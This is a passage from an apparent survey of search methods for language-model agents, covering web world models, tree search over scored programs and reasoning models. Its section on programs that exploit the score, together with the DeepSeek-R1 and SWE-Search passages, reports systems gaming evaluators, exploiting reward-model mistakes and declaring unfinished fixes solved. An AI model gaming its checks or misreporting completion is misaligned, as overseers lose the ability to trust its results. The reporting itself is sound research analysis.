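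The problem grows when the model imagines several steps. WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. The model tended to imagine helpful next actions that were not available on the page it had just predicted. All the imagined paths then looked promising, which made it hard for the evaluator to rank them.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measures whether predictions are specific enough to be useful. A judging model reads the prediction for one action and two real pages, one that followed that action and one that followed a different action, then picks the page that matches the prediction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judge was right 49.4% of the time with predictions from GPT-4o, 74.5% with those from Dreamer-7B, and 80.8% with those from a new model trained specifically to make the pages distinguishable.

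Better predictions also improved the agent's decisions. On a smaller version of WebArena, a plain GPT-4o agent completed 13.9% of the tasks. Choosing the best of five proposals raised this to 21.8%, and adding the new model's predictions raised it to 28.5%. The comparison is fair because all three versions ran in the same software. WebOperator completed 60.0% of a similar set of tasks, which shows how much the rest of the agent's design matters.

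Some information is missing from the page altogether. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, collected 800 pairs of situations in Android apps in which the screen and the next action were identical but the right prediction differed. For example, "paste" inserts whatever the user last copied, which the screen may not show. A world model that receives only the screen and the action can't get both halves of a pair right, and the three models they tested scored 0%. The table shows how one of them, Code2World-8B, did with more information:

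| What the world model receives | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Current screen and action | 0% |
| … and the full history of the session | 15.6% |
| … and a state summary based on the best agent memory tested | 35.4% |
| … and a state summary from a model trained to write them | 77.4% |
| … and the true hidden state | 86.5% |

The history contained everything needed to work out the hidden state, so the models scored low in the second and third rows because they had trouble using it. Sometimes the agent's memory correctly recorded what had happened to two objects, but the model then mixed them up. On a live website the problem is worse, because other users and the server also make changes that never appear in the agent's history.

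### When the predictions are perfect

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether accurate predictions would be enough, using 360 desktop tasks that ran on virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose complete state a program can save and restore. For each proposed action, the program saved the machine, took the action, recorded the real screenshot and restored the machine. A judging model therefore received the real result of each action. The replayed screens differed from the later ones in fewer than 1% of the states the team checked, so all three conditions for search held almost perfectly.

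They compared this with two methods that describe the future in words, WebDreamer and the newer R-WoM. Some versions of the agent also had a tutorial for the task. These are the success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with up to 50 actions and a view two steps ahead:

| What the judge sees | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| … and WebDreamer's predictions | 47.5% | – |
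| … and R-WoM's predictions | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| … and real future screenshots | 50.6% | 57.7% |

A tutorial alone added ten points, far more than any preview of future states. Real screenshots of those states added about three points without a tutorial and nothing measurable with one. R-WoM's written predictions lowered the score when a tutorial was provided.

The failures suggest why. Nguyen and colleagues used another model to classify 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had seen real screenshots. Most often, the agent stopped too early because it had wrongly judged the task complete. The next most common problem was that the judge did not identify which action made progress, and often chose one that had already failed. Koh and colleagues' result with the oracle had pointed to the same weakness two years earlier. Nguyen and colleagues' judges were fairly small models without special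 training, so stronger ones may make better use of the screenshots.

Training the evaluator may help more than improving the world model. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to rank possible actions in mobile apps from the current screen alone. It scored a correct action above a wrong one about 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the agent's own confidence. Adding predicted screens to its training changed the 96% figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. The evaluator without predictions raised the success rate on complete Android tasks by 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model that proposed the actions.

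Agents also have to decide when a prediction is worth asking for. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of a game or robot environment where they could try an action before taking it. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases. On average, most models did slightly worse with it than without it, apart from the GPT-5 models.

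For an irreversible action, prediction is still the only way to look ahead. But the agent must first recognise that the action is irreversible. If WebDreamer doesn't predict that a button places an order, it may click the button and place the order. These experiments measured how many tasks the agents completed, so they give little evidence of how often the agents placed unwanted orders or sent unwanted messages.

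## Search over programs that can be run and scored

Search is much easier when the agent's action is to write a program. The search can run each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, so a failed attempt has no lasting effect. It can return to an earlier version by copying a file, and running the same program on the same data usually gives nearly the same result. These three conditions often fail on live websites but mostly hold here. The search can also score each program by running it, so it doesn't have to rely on a language model's estimate.

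### From reasoning steps to complete programs

In Tree of Thoughts, most states are partial solutions, such as one or two of the three equations in a Game of 24. In most searches over programs, each state, or node of the tree, is a complete program with its score and any error messages. Each branch is a revision. In this made-up example, the task is to predict bicycle rentals, and a lower error is better:

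```
start
├── linear model                       error 0.62
│   └── add the hour of the day        error 0.48
│       ├── use decision trees         error 0.41
│       │   └── average two models     error 0.40
│       └── add the weather            crashed: unknown column
│           └── correct the name       error 0.46
└── neural network                     error 0.70
```

When each node is a complete program that can be run and scored, the search is for the best node rather than the best path, as Wei and colleagues observe in their survey of tree search. The search can stop at any time and return the best program so far, whereas in the Game of 24, two of the three equations are worth nothing without the third. The evaluator also doesn't have to guess where an unfinished solution will lead.

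LATS already revised whole programs this way on the short HumanEval problems, but those are finished once all the tests pass. Most tasks in this section have scores that can keep improving, such as forecast error, so a search may revise a program hundreds of times.

### Google's search over scientific software

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). It works on any scientific task where a program's output can receive a numerical score. The search repeats four steps:

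1. It picks one program from the tree.
2. It gives the language model a description of the task, the scoring rule, information about the data, and the chosen program with its score and output logs. The prompt can also include a research idea, such as a summary of a published method.
3. The model writes one new version of the program.
4. The sandbox runs and scores the new version, which joins the tree as a child of the old one.

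To choose a program u in the first step, the search looks for the highest value of

priority(u) = R(u) + c · (1/n) · √N / (1 + V(u))

R(u) is the program's rank by score among all n programs so far. Because the formula uses ranks, it works the same way whether a task measures error in percent or in hospital patients. V(u) is 1 plus the number of programs that descend from u, N is the sum of V over the whole tree, and c was set to 1. As in UCT, the second term favours programs that the search has developed less.

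Suppose ranks run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best. The search has revised its initial program twice, producing A, the best program so far, and B, the second best. It has also revised A three times, and each result was worse than B. A's priority is now about 1.12 and B's is about 1.11, so the search revises A once more. If that result is also worse than B, A's priority drops to about 1.10, B's rises to about 1.13, and the search revises B next.

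Unlike standard Monte Carlo tree search, ERA compares all the programs in the tree at once, because a model can always write another revision of any of them. ERA also has no simulation step, since each program already has its own score.

### Results on cells, hospitals and integrals

One task was to combine single-cell measurements of gene activity from different laboratories. A good program removes differences caused by equipment and procedures but keeps the biological ones. Each search tried 500 programs in about seven hours, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap Google model. The final test used about 1.7 million cells from other datasets.

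The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. The prompt had described one existing method, and on attempt 429 the model added a correction step from another. Aygün and colleagues ran searches from 87 starting ideas, and 40 of them produced programs that beat every method on the public leaderboard. Many of these ideas came from published papers, so the search mostly improved and combined what scientists had already invented.

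ERA also forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Over the 2024–25 season, its average error was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates from many expert teams. But ERA made its forecasts afterwards, with data as they stood in May 2025, while the teams used the figures available each week. In a separate comparison over three weeks in April 2025, the combined forecast did better, with an error of 12.9 compared with 14.4 for the same ERA model. ERA also wrote a hybrid of two other methods, which had the lowest error, 11.6.

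ERA's program for numerical integration was tested on 19 integrals that a widely used Python routine gets wrong, and it came within 3% of the right answer on 17. ERA had developed the program on 19 other integrals, so the program had not simply stored the answers.

### Search compared with a thousand separate attempts

Aygün and colleagues also tested whether the tree was necessary. They compared a search of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 programs written independently, using five models. The flu task was to forecast the disease's spread, and the figures are the best of three runs:

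| Model | Cell data, 1,000 attempts | Cell data, search | Flu error, 1,000 attempts | Flu error, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Higher scores are better for the cell data, and lower scores are better for flu. The search did better in nine of the ten comparisons while using about an eighth as many programs. This is stronger evidence for search than most results on reasoning in text, where picking the best of a few finished answers often did as well as search.

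Claude Sonnet 4.6's two gains and GPT-5's small loss on the cell data are too small to mean much, because scores typically vary between runs by about 0.01 on the cell data and about 1 on flu. The scores come from validation data, which the researchers use to compare programs during development, so they don't show how well the programs would do on new data.

The benefit did not shrink steadily as models improved. On the flu task, search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the five models, the most, lowering its error by 21%. Aygün and colleagues expect that better models will eventually solve today's difficult tasks in one attempt, as GPT-5 nearly did with the cell data, and that search will then be useful mainly on harder ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gain may have changed. But there is no sign in the results that search had stopped helping the best models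 by early 2026.

### Fix, improve or start again

Searching over programs involves choosing when to repair a broken program, improve a working one or start afresh. AIDE (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a system for machine-learning tasks, uses a fixed rule for this. It first writes a set number of independent drafts. After that, it repairs a program that has crashed, up to a limit on repeated repairs, and otherwise improves the best working program. Each improvement changes only one thing, so that its effect on the score is clear. To keep the prompt from growing too long, AIDE includes a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history.

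MLE-bench is a collection of past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. On its easier part, AIDE raised the share of competitions where OpenAI's o1-preview would have won a medal from 7.6% to 36.4%. Some of this gain came from fixing errors, since the share of valid entries rose from 63.6% to 92.4%. However, this compares a long search with the model working without AIDE, not with many independent attempts.

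On the full benchmark, counting the best of six AIDE runs instead of one nearly doubled the number of medals, so a single run missed many good programs that another run found. This is probably because AIDE keeps improving its current best program even when a different approach would eventually do better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AIDE with human experts on seven AI research tasks. AIDE was ahead after six hours, but the experts overtook it when they had more time. On one task, AIDE kept making similar small repairs instead of finding a new strategy.

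*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes a method that uses scores to choose, at every node, between writing a new answer and refining one of the existing answers. It estimates the range of scores each option is likely to produce, draws one random score from each range and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide range, so it still gets some tries.

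In one version, each range is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which both start at 0.5. A result with score r, between 0 and 1, adds r to α and 1 − r to β. Suppose three new answers scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while two refinements scored 0.7 and 0.8. New answers then have α = 1.1 and β = 2.9, with an average of about 0.28. Refinements have α = 2 and β = 1, with an average of about 0.67. The search will write a new answer about 12% of the time and refine an existing one the rest of the time.

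Misaki and colleagues compared adaptive branching with repeated independent attempts, using the same number of model calls. On competitive programming problems, GPT-4o did better with adaptive branching at most budgets. With the open model DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal up to 64 calls, after which adaptive branching did better. Adaptive branching also did better on two of three Kaggle tasks. On the third, one version of it did best and another did slightly worse than independent attempts. The advantage seems to depend on having enough calls to learn which option works, though both models tested are now old.

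### When a model judges the experiments

A single number doesn't always show whether an experiment went well. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also from Sakana AI, that carries out machine-learning research and writes a paper about it. Each node holds an experiment's plan, code, results, running time, error messages and graphs, along with a vision model's comments on the graphs. The search sometimes picks a broken experiment to repair. Otherwise, a language model chooses which working experiment to develop, based on their results and graphs.

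The work has four stages: building a prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and testing which parts of the method matter. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point of the next. The system's "aggregation nodes" only average the results of repeated runs, rather than merging different solutions as Graph of Thoughts does.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it as agreed. People had chosen three research ideas from about forty and picked the best manuscript from several complete runs of each. The result therefore depended on repeated attempts and human judgment as well as tree search, and the researchers did not measure how much the tree search contributed.

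Software repair has a similar difficulty because the tests that determine whether a repair is right are often hidden from the agent. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to 300 problems from real software projects. Each node records the state of the project's files, so the search can return to an earlier version. The agent searches the code, plans and makes edits, and runs existing tests or writes new ones. A language model scores each state and explains the score, and the agent reads this explanation if the search returns to the previous state.

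In one case, the agent's edits passed the tests it ran, and it declared the problem solved. The evaluator gave the result a low score because the tests had left out some cases. When the search went back, the agent wrote further tests, which failed, and then corrected the code. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Agent without search | SWE-Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 31.0 |
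| GPT-4o mini | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6 | 17.7 |

The gains are between 4 and 7 percentage points, but some of this may come from trying more often, since the search could run for 100 iterations and was compared with the ordinary agent. When the search had found a correct repair, choosing the final answer by the evaluator's scores selected it only 73% of the time. A debate between several copies of a model raised this to 84%. ERA instead chooses by the program's measured score.

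### AlphaEvolve's population of programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google system from 2025, keeps a population of programs instead of a tree. It repeatedly selects some of the better programs and shows them to a language model, which writes new variants (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). An evaluator, usually a short program written by the user, runs and scores the variants, and the better ones become the basis for the next round.

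Each program in a tree is a revision of exactly one earlier program, whereas a new program in an evolving population can draw on several. Weaker programs also tend to drop out of an evolving population, while ERA keeps every program it has written and may return to any of them.

As a result, the population may fill up with near-copies of the current best program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to keep it varied. "Islands" are groups of programs that evolve mostly separately. An algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, for example the best in each range of length, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher.

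Using different models can also add variety. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model produced different approaches. On one simple problem, the cheap model beat the best published result for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls. It never found the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem.

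For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, so one slow call to a language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

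### Combining earlier programs

Writing a new program from several old ones resembles aggregation in Graph of Thoughts. Aygün and colleagues used ERA to test this kind of combination on all 55 pairs of 11 programs for the cell data. For each pair, a language model explained how the two methods differed, and a new search received this explanation with an instruction to combine the best parts of both.

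The hybrid beat both parents in 24 of the 55 cases, one parent in 22 and neither in 9. Each hybrid came from a complete new search, so some of these wins could be luck. If the hybrid and its parents were equally good on average, the hybrid would come first in about a third of the cases, or about 18. The actual count of 24 is higher, but not by a wide margin. On COVID-19 forecasts, 11 of 26 hybrids beat both parents, a similar share.

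Merging worked poorly when language models had to combine facts from different branches without a reliable score. In program search, the models also produced some bad combinations, but running the programs showed which to discard.

### Slow and incomplete tests

A search can improve its programs only as fast as it can run them. In ERA's experiments, programs took an average of 1.2 minutes to run on COVID-19 forecasts, 8 minutes on the cell data and 53 minutes on a general forecasting benchmark. Predicting the activity of a zebrafish's brain cells took 192 minutes per program on a graphics processor. ERA's scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs. At 192 minutes each, even 300 programs would take 960 hours of processor time.

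Running programs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve reached a good result sooner with 20 parallel processes than with 2, but needed more model calls in total.

A smaller test saves time but may miss problems that appear only at full scale. ERA developed its cell-data programs on only 20,000 cells, where memory was not a problem, so the search did not favour programs that use less of it. On the much larger final datasets, some programs ran out of memory or time. The weakest runs for three of the methods completed only 30, 45 and 57 of the 78 final measurements.

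The paper that The AI Scientist-v2 got accepted had a more serious flaw. Yamada and colleagues inspected its code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A model can do well on such a test by remembering examples, so the results may be unreliable. The search had judged experiments by their results and graphs, which don't show the overlap, and the reviewers saw only the paper.

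### Programs that exploit the score

A search can also find a program that scores well for the wrong reason. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the mathematical problem. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at a thousand points. A search could find a function that is positive at those points but negative between them. The search keeps whatever scores highest, so this can happen without any intention to cheat, and each further program it tries is another chance to find a loophole.

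ERA found shortcuts of this kind when modeling a simulated zebrafish brain. The researchers wanted an explanation of the brain's activity, but the original score rewarded good predictions. Without a wiring diagram, the search produced models that predicted activity from statistical patterns and did not represent how the cells influence one another. When the researchers supplied the diagram, the search recovered the real connections.

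Whether a trick counts as cheating depends on the purpose. One version of ERA's prompt for Kaggle competitions included advice to check the data for "potential leaks", meaning accidental clues to the answers. This is common advice for winning a competition, but a program that relied on such a leak would be useless in scientific work.

Testing the final program on new data catches a program that exploits peculiarities of the data used in the search. It does not help if the new data share a flaw with the old data or if the score measures the wrong thing, so people still have to read the code. Experts who inspected 33 of ERA's cell-data programs found that two did not use the method they were supposed to.

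Designing a good score can take a lot of work. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician has to do this and also prove that a pattern found by AlphaEvolve holds in general. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

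Some problems allow a score that is very hard to exploit. In a 2026 project, researchers used ERA to look for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical defects in space left over from the early universe. The score compared each proposed formula with precise numerical results at randomly chosen values, so a wrong formula could score well only by closely matching the results at values the search had not picked. The search found six different ways to derive a solution.

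## Reasoning models: search learned in training, and its limits in acting agents

In nearly all the methods described so far, a program outside the model tracks the branches and selects which one to extend. A reasoning model does much of this in its own text. It tries a step, detects a problem, writes something like "wait", and goes back to try another. Developers trained models to do this by having them imitate written-out searches or by rewarding correct answers.

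### Stream of Search: learning from written-out mistakes

Most of the text that models learn from shows finished solutions without the failed attempts that came before. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model solves problems better after training on whole searches, including the dead ends.

They used Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target between 10 and 100. Ordinary programs played the game with 12 versions of breadth-first and depth-first search, guided by simple measures such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target. Only about 57% of the 500,000 recorded searches reached the target.

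Each search became one long text. This is a shortened version of one of them:

```
numbers 74 24 36 44, target 18
    74 − 44 = 30    left: 24 36 30
    44 − 36 = 8     left: 74 24 8
    (three more first steps)
move to 24 36 30
    36 − 24 = 12    left: 30 12
    (four more steps from here, then five from each of the other four states)
move to 30 12
    30 − 12 = 18    goal reached
```

The full search tries 31 operations to find a solution that needs three. Backtracking is a line of text that names the state to continue from. In Tree of Thoughts, the program leaves a failed branch out of the model's next prompt, but here the failed branch stays in the context and uses tokens. With five starting numbers, a single search could reach 60,000 tokens, so Gandhi and colleagues used only four.

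They trained a small, 250-million-parameter model on these searches and an identical one on a shortest correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% and the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%, although the searches contained only about 285,000 correct solutions.

Part of this advantage comes from having more tries. A problem counted as solved if a correct solution appeared anywhere in the text, and the search model could test dozens of steps before it ran out of space, while the other model wrote a single solution. Sampling the other model many times and checking each answer would have been a fairer comparison. The search model also did slightly worse than the programs it had learned from, although it had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per search.

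Further training with rewards for correct answers raised its score by another five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the recorded search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 programs could solve. The second set is the better test of whether the models had found new ways to search, because one of the other programs might have solved the problems in the first set.

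*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to make better use of failed searches. The method inserts the next correct step into a search that missed it, removes everything after that step, and has the model continue from there. The model can learn from the result more easily because it still resembles something the model would write.

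Gandhi and colleagues expected outside programs such as Tree of Thoughts to be more efficient at first on harder tasks, but thought search inside the model might do better in the longer run.

### DeepSeek-R1: rewarding only the answer

Less than a year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a large model to reason without first showing it any examples of searches. For each question, the model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers. Simple rules checked whether the final result was right, or whether a program passed its tests, and whether the answer had the required format. The training method, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

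Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Leaving format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal.

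During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its steps and try alternatives. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and went back over its work. No rule required this, but longer answers with more checking were presumably right more often, so the training reinforced them. R1 went through several further training stages, which made the reasoning easier to read and stopped it from mixing languages.

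The base model may already have seen other models' reasoning on the internet. To test whether this mattered, the DeepSeek team applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, released before the first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. So the reward can improve reasoning without such examples, though the result was far below R1's.

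The team had also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The model divided its answer into marked steps, and a value model (a trained evaluator) guided the search. The team then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle. DeepMind had used a similar cycle to improve its Go programs.

The search ran into two problems. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so the team limited how far the search could extend each state, and it then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guided every step, but it was hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning. Without a better value model, further rounds of search could bring little improvement.

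Process reward models, which score each reasoning step, had similar difficulties. Steps were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. In large-scale training, the reasoning model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Checking only the final answer avoids these problems but works only for questions whose answers can be checked.

The team gives no scores for these attempts and says the methods could still work despite its failures. It also says that tree search can improve a finished model's answers when a good value model is available.

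Smaller models could learn from R1's reasoning by imitation, much as in Stream of Search. The team trained several on 800,000 samples from R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% when trained by imitation, compared with 47.0% when trained by reinforcement learning alone. Written-out reasoning seems to be very good training material if a strong enough model or program writes it.

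### Tree-Structured Language Modeling

Other researchers still train on search trees. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search within reinforcement learning. It chooses where to search next from all the unexplored ends of the tree, rather than walking down from the root each time. It then collects correct, incorrect and incomplete solutions, with a value for every step.

*TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026), short for Tree-Structured Language Modeling, goes further and teaches the model to write the tree itself. At each state, the model lists several next steps in one go and ends each with a marker that means "continue", "dead end" or "goal". Because it writes the steps one after another, it can avoid repeating itself, whereas independent samples often repeat each other. A program then copies each step marked "continue" into a separate text, and the model continues from there.

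With the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10, part of such a tree might look like this:

```
10 − 4 = 6    (left: 5 6 6)     continue
│   5 × 6 = 30    (left: 6 30)      continue
│   │   30 − 6 = 24   (left: 24)      goal
│   6 + 6 = 12    (left: 5 12)      dead end
4 + 5 = 9     (left: 6 9 10)    continue
```

When the model works on the state 5, 6 and 6, it doesn't have to read anything from the branch below 4 + 5, whereas a stream of search would keep everything in the same text. The method still needs an outside program to split the branches and choose their order, but the model has learned to propose and judge the steps together.

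Kim and colleagues compared five methods, all based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| | Trained on single solutions | Trained on whole searches as one text | Reinforcement learning | Tree of Thoughts, any of 100 correct | Tree-Structured Language Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 17.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 | 32.0 | 100 |
| Grid mazes up to 10 × 10 | 78.2 | 99.7 | 24.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
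| Larger mazes, up to 20 × 20 | 33.0 | 81.1 | 6.0 | 42.7 | 91.5 |
| Logic problems (ProntoQA) | 99.7 | 97.5 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 61.6 |

The most informative comparison is with the model trained on whole searches as one text. Both models learned from failed steps as well as good ones, but separating the branches raised the score on the Game of 24 from 47% to 100%. One likely reason is the length of the single text, which lists 48 possible first steps for a puzzle and up to 24 more after each, so a full search runs to thousands of lines.

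The new model also recognised nearly all impossible puzzles, ending its search without an answer on 97 of 100, whereas the other trained models almost always made up an answer. It solved every solvable puzzle in the test, so it wasn't giving up too easily. But because it considered at most five steps per state, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a puzzle has no solution.

These results are weak evidence about large reasoning models. Kim and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning version as similar to OpenAI's o1, but it did much worse than simple imitation on the mazes, which suggests that its training had not worked well. Tree of Thoughts used the model trained on single solutions, which had never learned to judge a bad step. The paper also gives inconsistent Tree of Thoughts scores for the Game of 24, with 17% in one passage and 32% in the table.

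The printed Game of 24 example also contains a mistake. It makes 9 from 4 and 5, uses the 9 to make 15, and then uses the same 9 again to reach 24. The rules forbid this, but the only check described for the test is that the final expression equals 24. A stricter check might lower some of the scores.

On word problems, where there is no exact tree to copy, the advantage nearly disappears. The method reached 67.2% when a correct answer in any of several finished branches counted, and 71.1% with ten steps per state instead of five. Someone would still have to pick the right branch. The method also depends on the quality of the example trees, which for word problems came from another language model. Kim and colleagues don't expect it to transfer easily to tasks such as creative writing.

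### Tree wrappers compared with reasoning models

Newer programs like Tree of Thoughts continue to improve on the original. In *Chain or tree?* (2025), a chain of thought solved 28% of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, Tree of Thoughts solved 36%, and the new Matrix of Thought method solved 66%. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% for the better of two runs, using about 15,300 tokens, fewer than Tree of Thoughts. The scores come from different set-ups, so they can't be used to rank the newer methods.

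None of these results shows how a strong reasoning model would do on the same puzzles with the same amount of computation. *StyleBench* (2025) includes such a model, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and prints five models' replies to the puzzle 2, 2, 7, 10. gpt-oss-120b gave no answer with either the chain or the tree prompt. This can't support a comparison, because it is only one puzzle and the table wrongly marks "no solution" as correct for other models, when (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24.

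The closest test to an equal-compute comparison uses voting instead of tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen GPT-4o answers take about 11,400 tokens, more than one R1 answer, but the paper reports that a vote among them barely raised the score.

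The paper's explanation is that separate samples can't build on each other, while R1 can go back and correct itself. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, data and training. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a better measure of what the extra training achieved, because V3 shares R1's base model and has had less training in reasoning. The gain is still very large, from V3's 39.2% on AIME 2024 to R1's 79.8%. The missing comparison is a tree search around V3 that uses as many tokens as R1.

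For short problems that can be solved in text, a wrapper probably adds much less to a reasoning model than it added to GPT-4 in 2023. A reasoning model often reconsiders a step unprompted, while GPT-4 needed a program to make it do so. R1 also uses more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on easy competition problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

A wrapper still adds control over the search. It can run an exact check after a step, before the model builds on a mistake. It can keep a failed branch out of the model's input, which made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' puzzles. It can also force the model to try a different approach, which helps because R1 sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. All of this requires a good check, or at least a good rule for when to switch.

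### Running several chains in parallel

A simpler way to escape a wrong line of reasoning is parallel reasoning, in which the model writes several complete chains independently and a program chooses among the answers or has a model merge them into a new one. Self-consistency, the oldest version, takes a majority vote. Unlike tree search, parallel reasoning doesn't require scoring unfinished chains, and all the chains can run at once.

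Voting helps reasoning models too. On AIME 2024, these are the percentages correct:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's reasoning | 55.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

Voting selects the right answer only if that answer is the most common one. GPT-4o was rarely right, so voting hardly helped. The 7-billion-parameter model was right often enough for the correct answer to outnumber each of its scattered wrong answers, and with 64 chains it matched a model more than four times its size.

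At least one of R1's 64 chains was right on 27 of the competition's 30 questions (90.0%), and the vote got 26 of those. A perfect way of choosing among the chains would have gained only one more question. The other three required a line of reasoning that none of the 64 chains contained, so no method of selection could have solved them.

Merging can sometimes do so by joining the good parts of different chains. But the model can also make mistakes when merging, as in the sorting run from Graph of Thoughts. Selection at least returns an answer that one complete chain supports.

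### Why a thought cannot replace an observation

The extra training in reasoning helped more on some tasks than on others. R1 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME 2024 math competition, but only 30.1% against 24.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 49.2% against 42.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One of many differences between these tasks is that a competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question doesn't contain the answer and a bug report often doesn't contain the cause.

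Suppose a program passes customer records through five stages and then saves them, and the saved file is empty. The agent has read the code and the bug report, but neither makes one stage more likely than another to have dropped the records, so each has a probability of 20%.

The agent can now think for as long as it likes, whether by writing a page on each stage, building a tree with five branches, or running 64 chains and taking a vote. The stage it picks will still be the faulty one only 20% of the time, because all that text comes from the same evidence. A long argument for stage three may make the agent more confident without making that stage more likely to be at fault.

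One test settles the question. The agent runs the program and prints the number of records after each stage:

```
after stage 1:   5,000
after stage 2:   5,000
after stage 3:   5,000
after stage 4:       0
after stage 5:       0
```

The test traced the lost records to stage four and ruled out the other four stages. Without it, the agent could repair the stages one by one and check the file after each repair, but it would need three repairs on average to reach the faulty stage. Each repair would also test a stage, but more slowly, and might introduce a new bug.

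Reasoning still helped the agent narrow the possible causes to five and come up with one test that would distinguish them all. It could have replaced the test if the code had contained an obvious mistake that the agent had overlooked. But once reasoning has brought out what the text already implies, only new information can change how likely each cause is.

### Longer thoughts or more actions on websites

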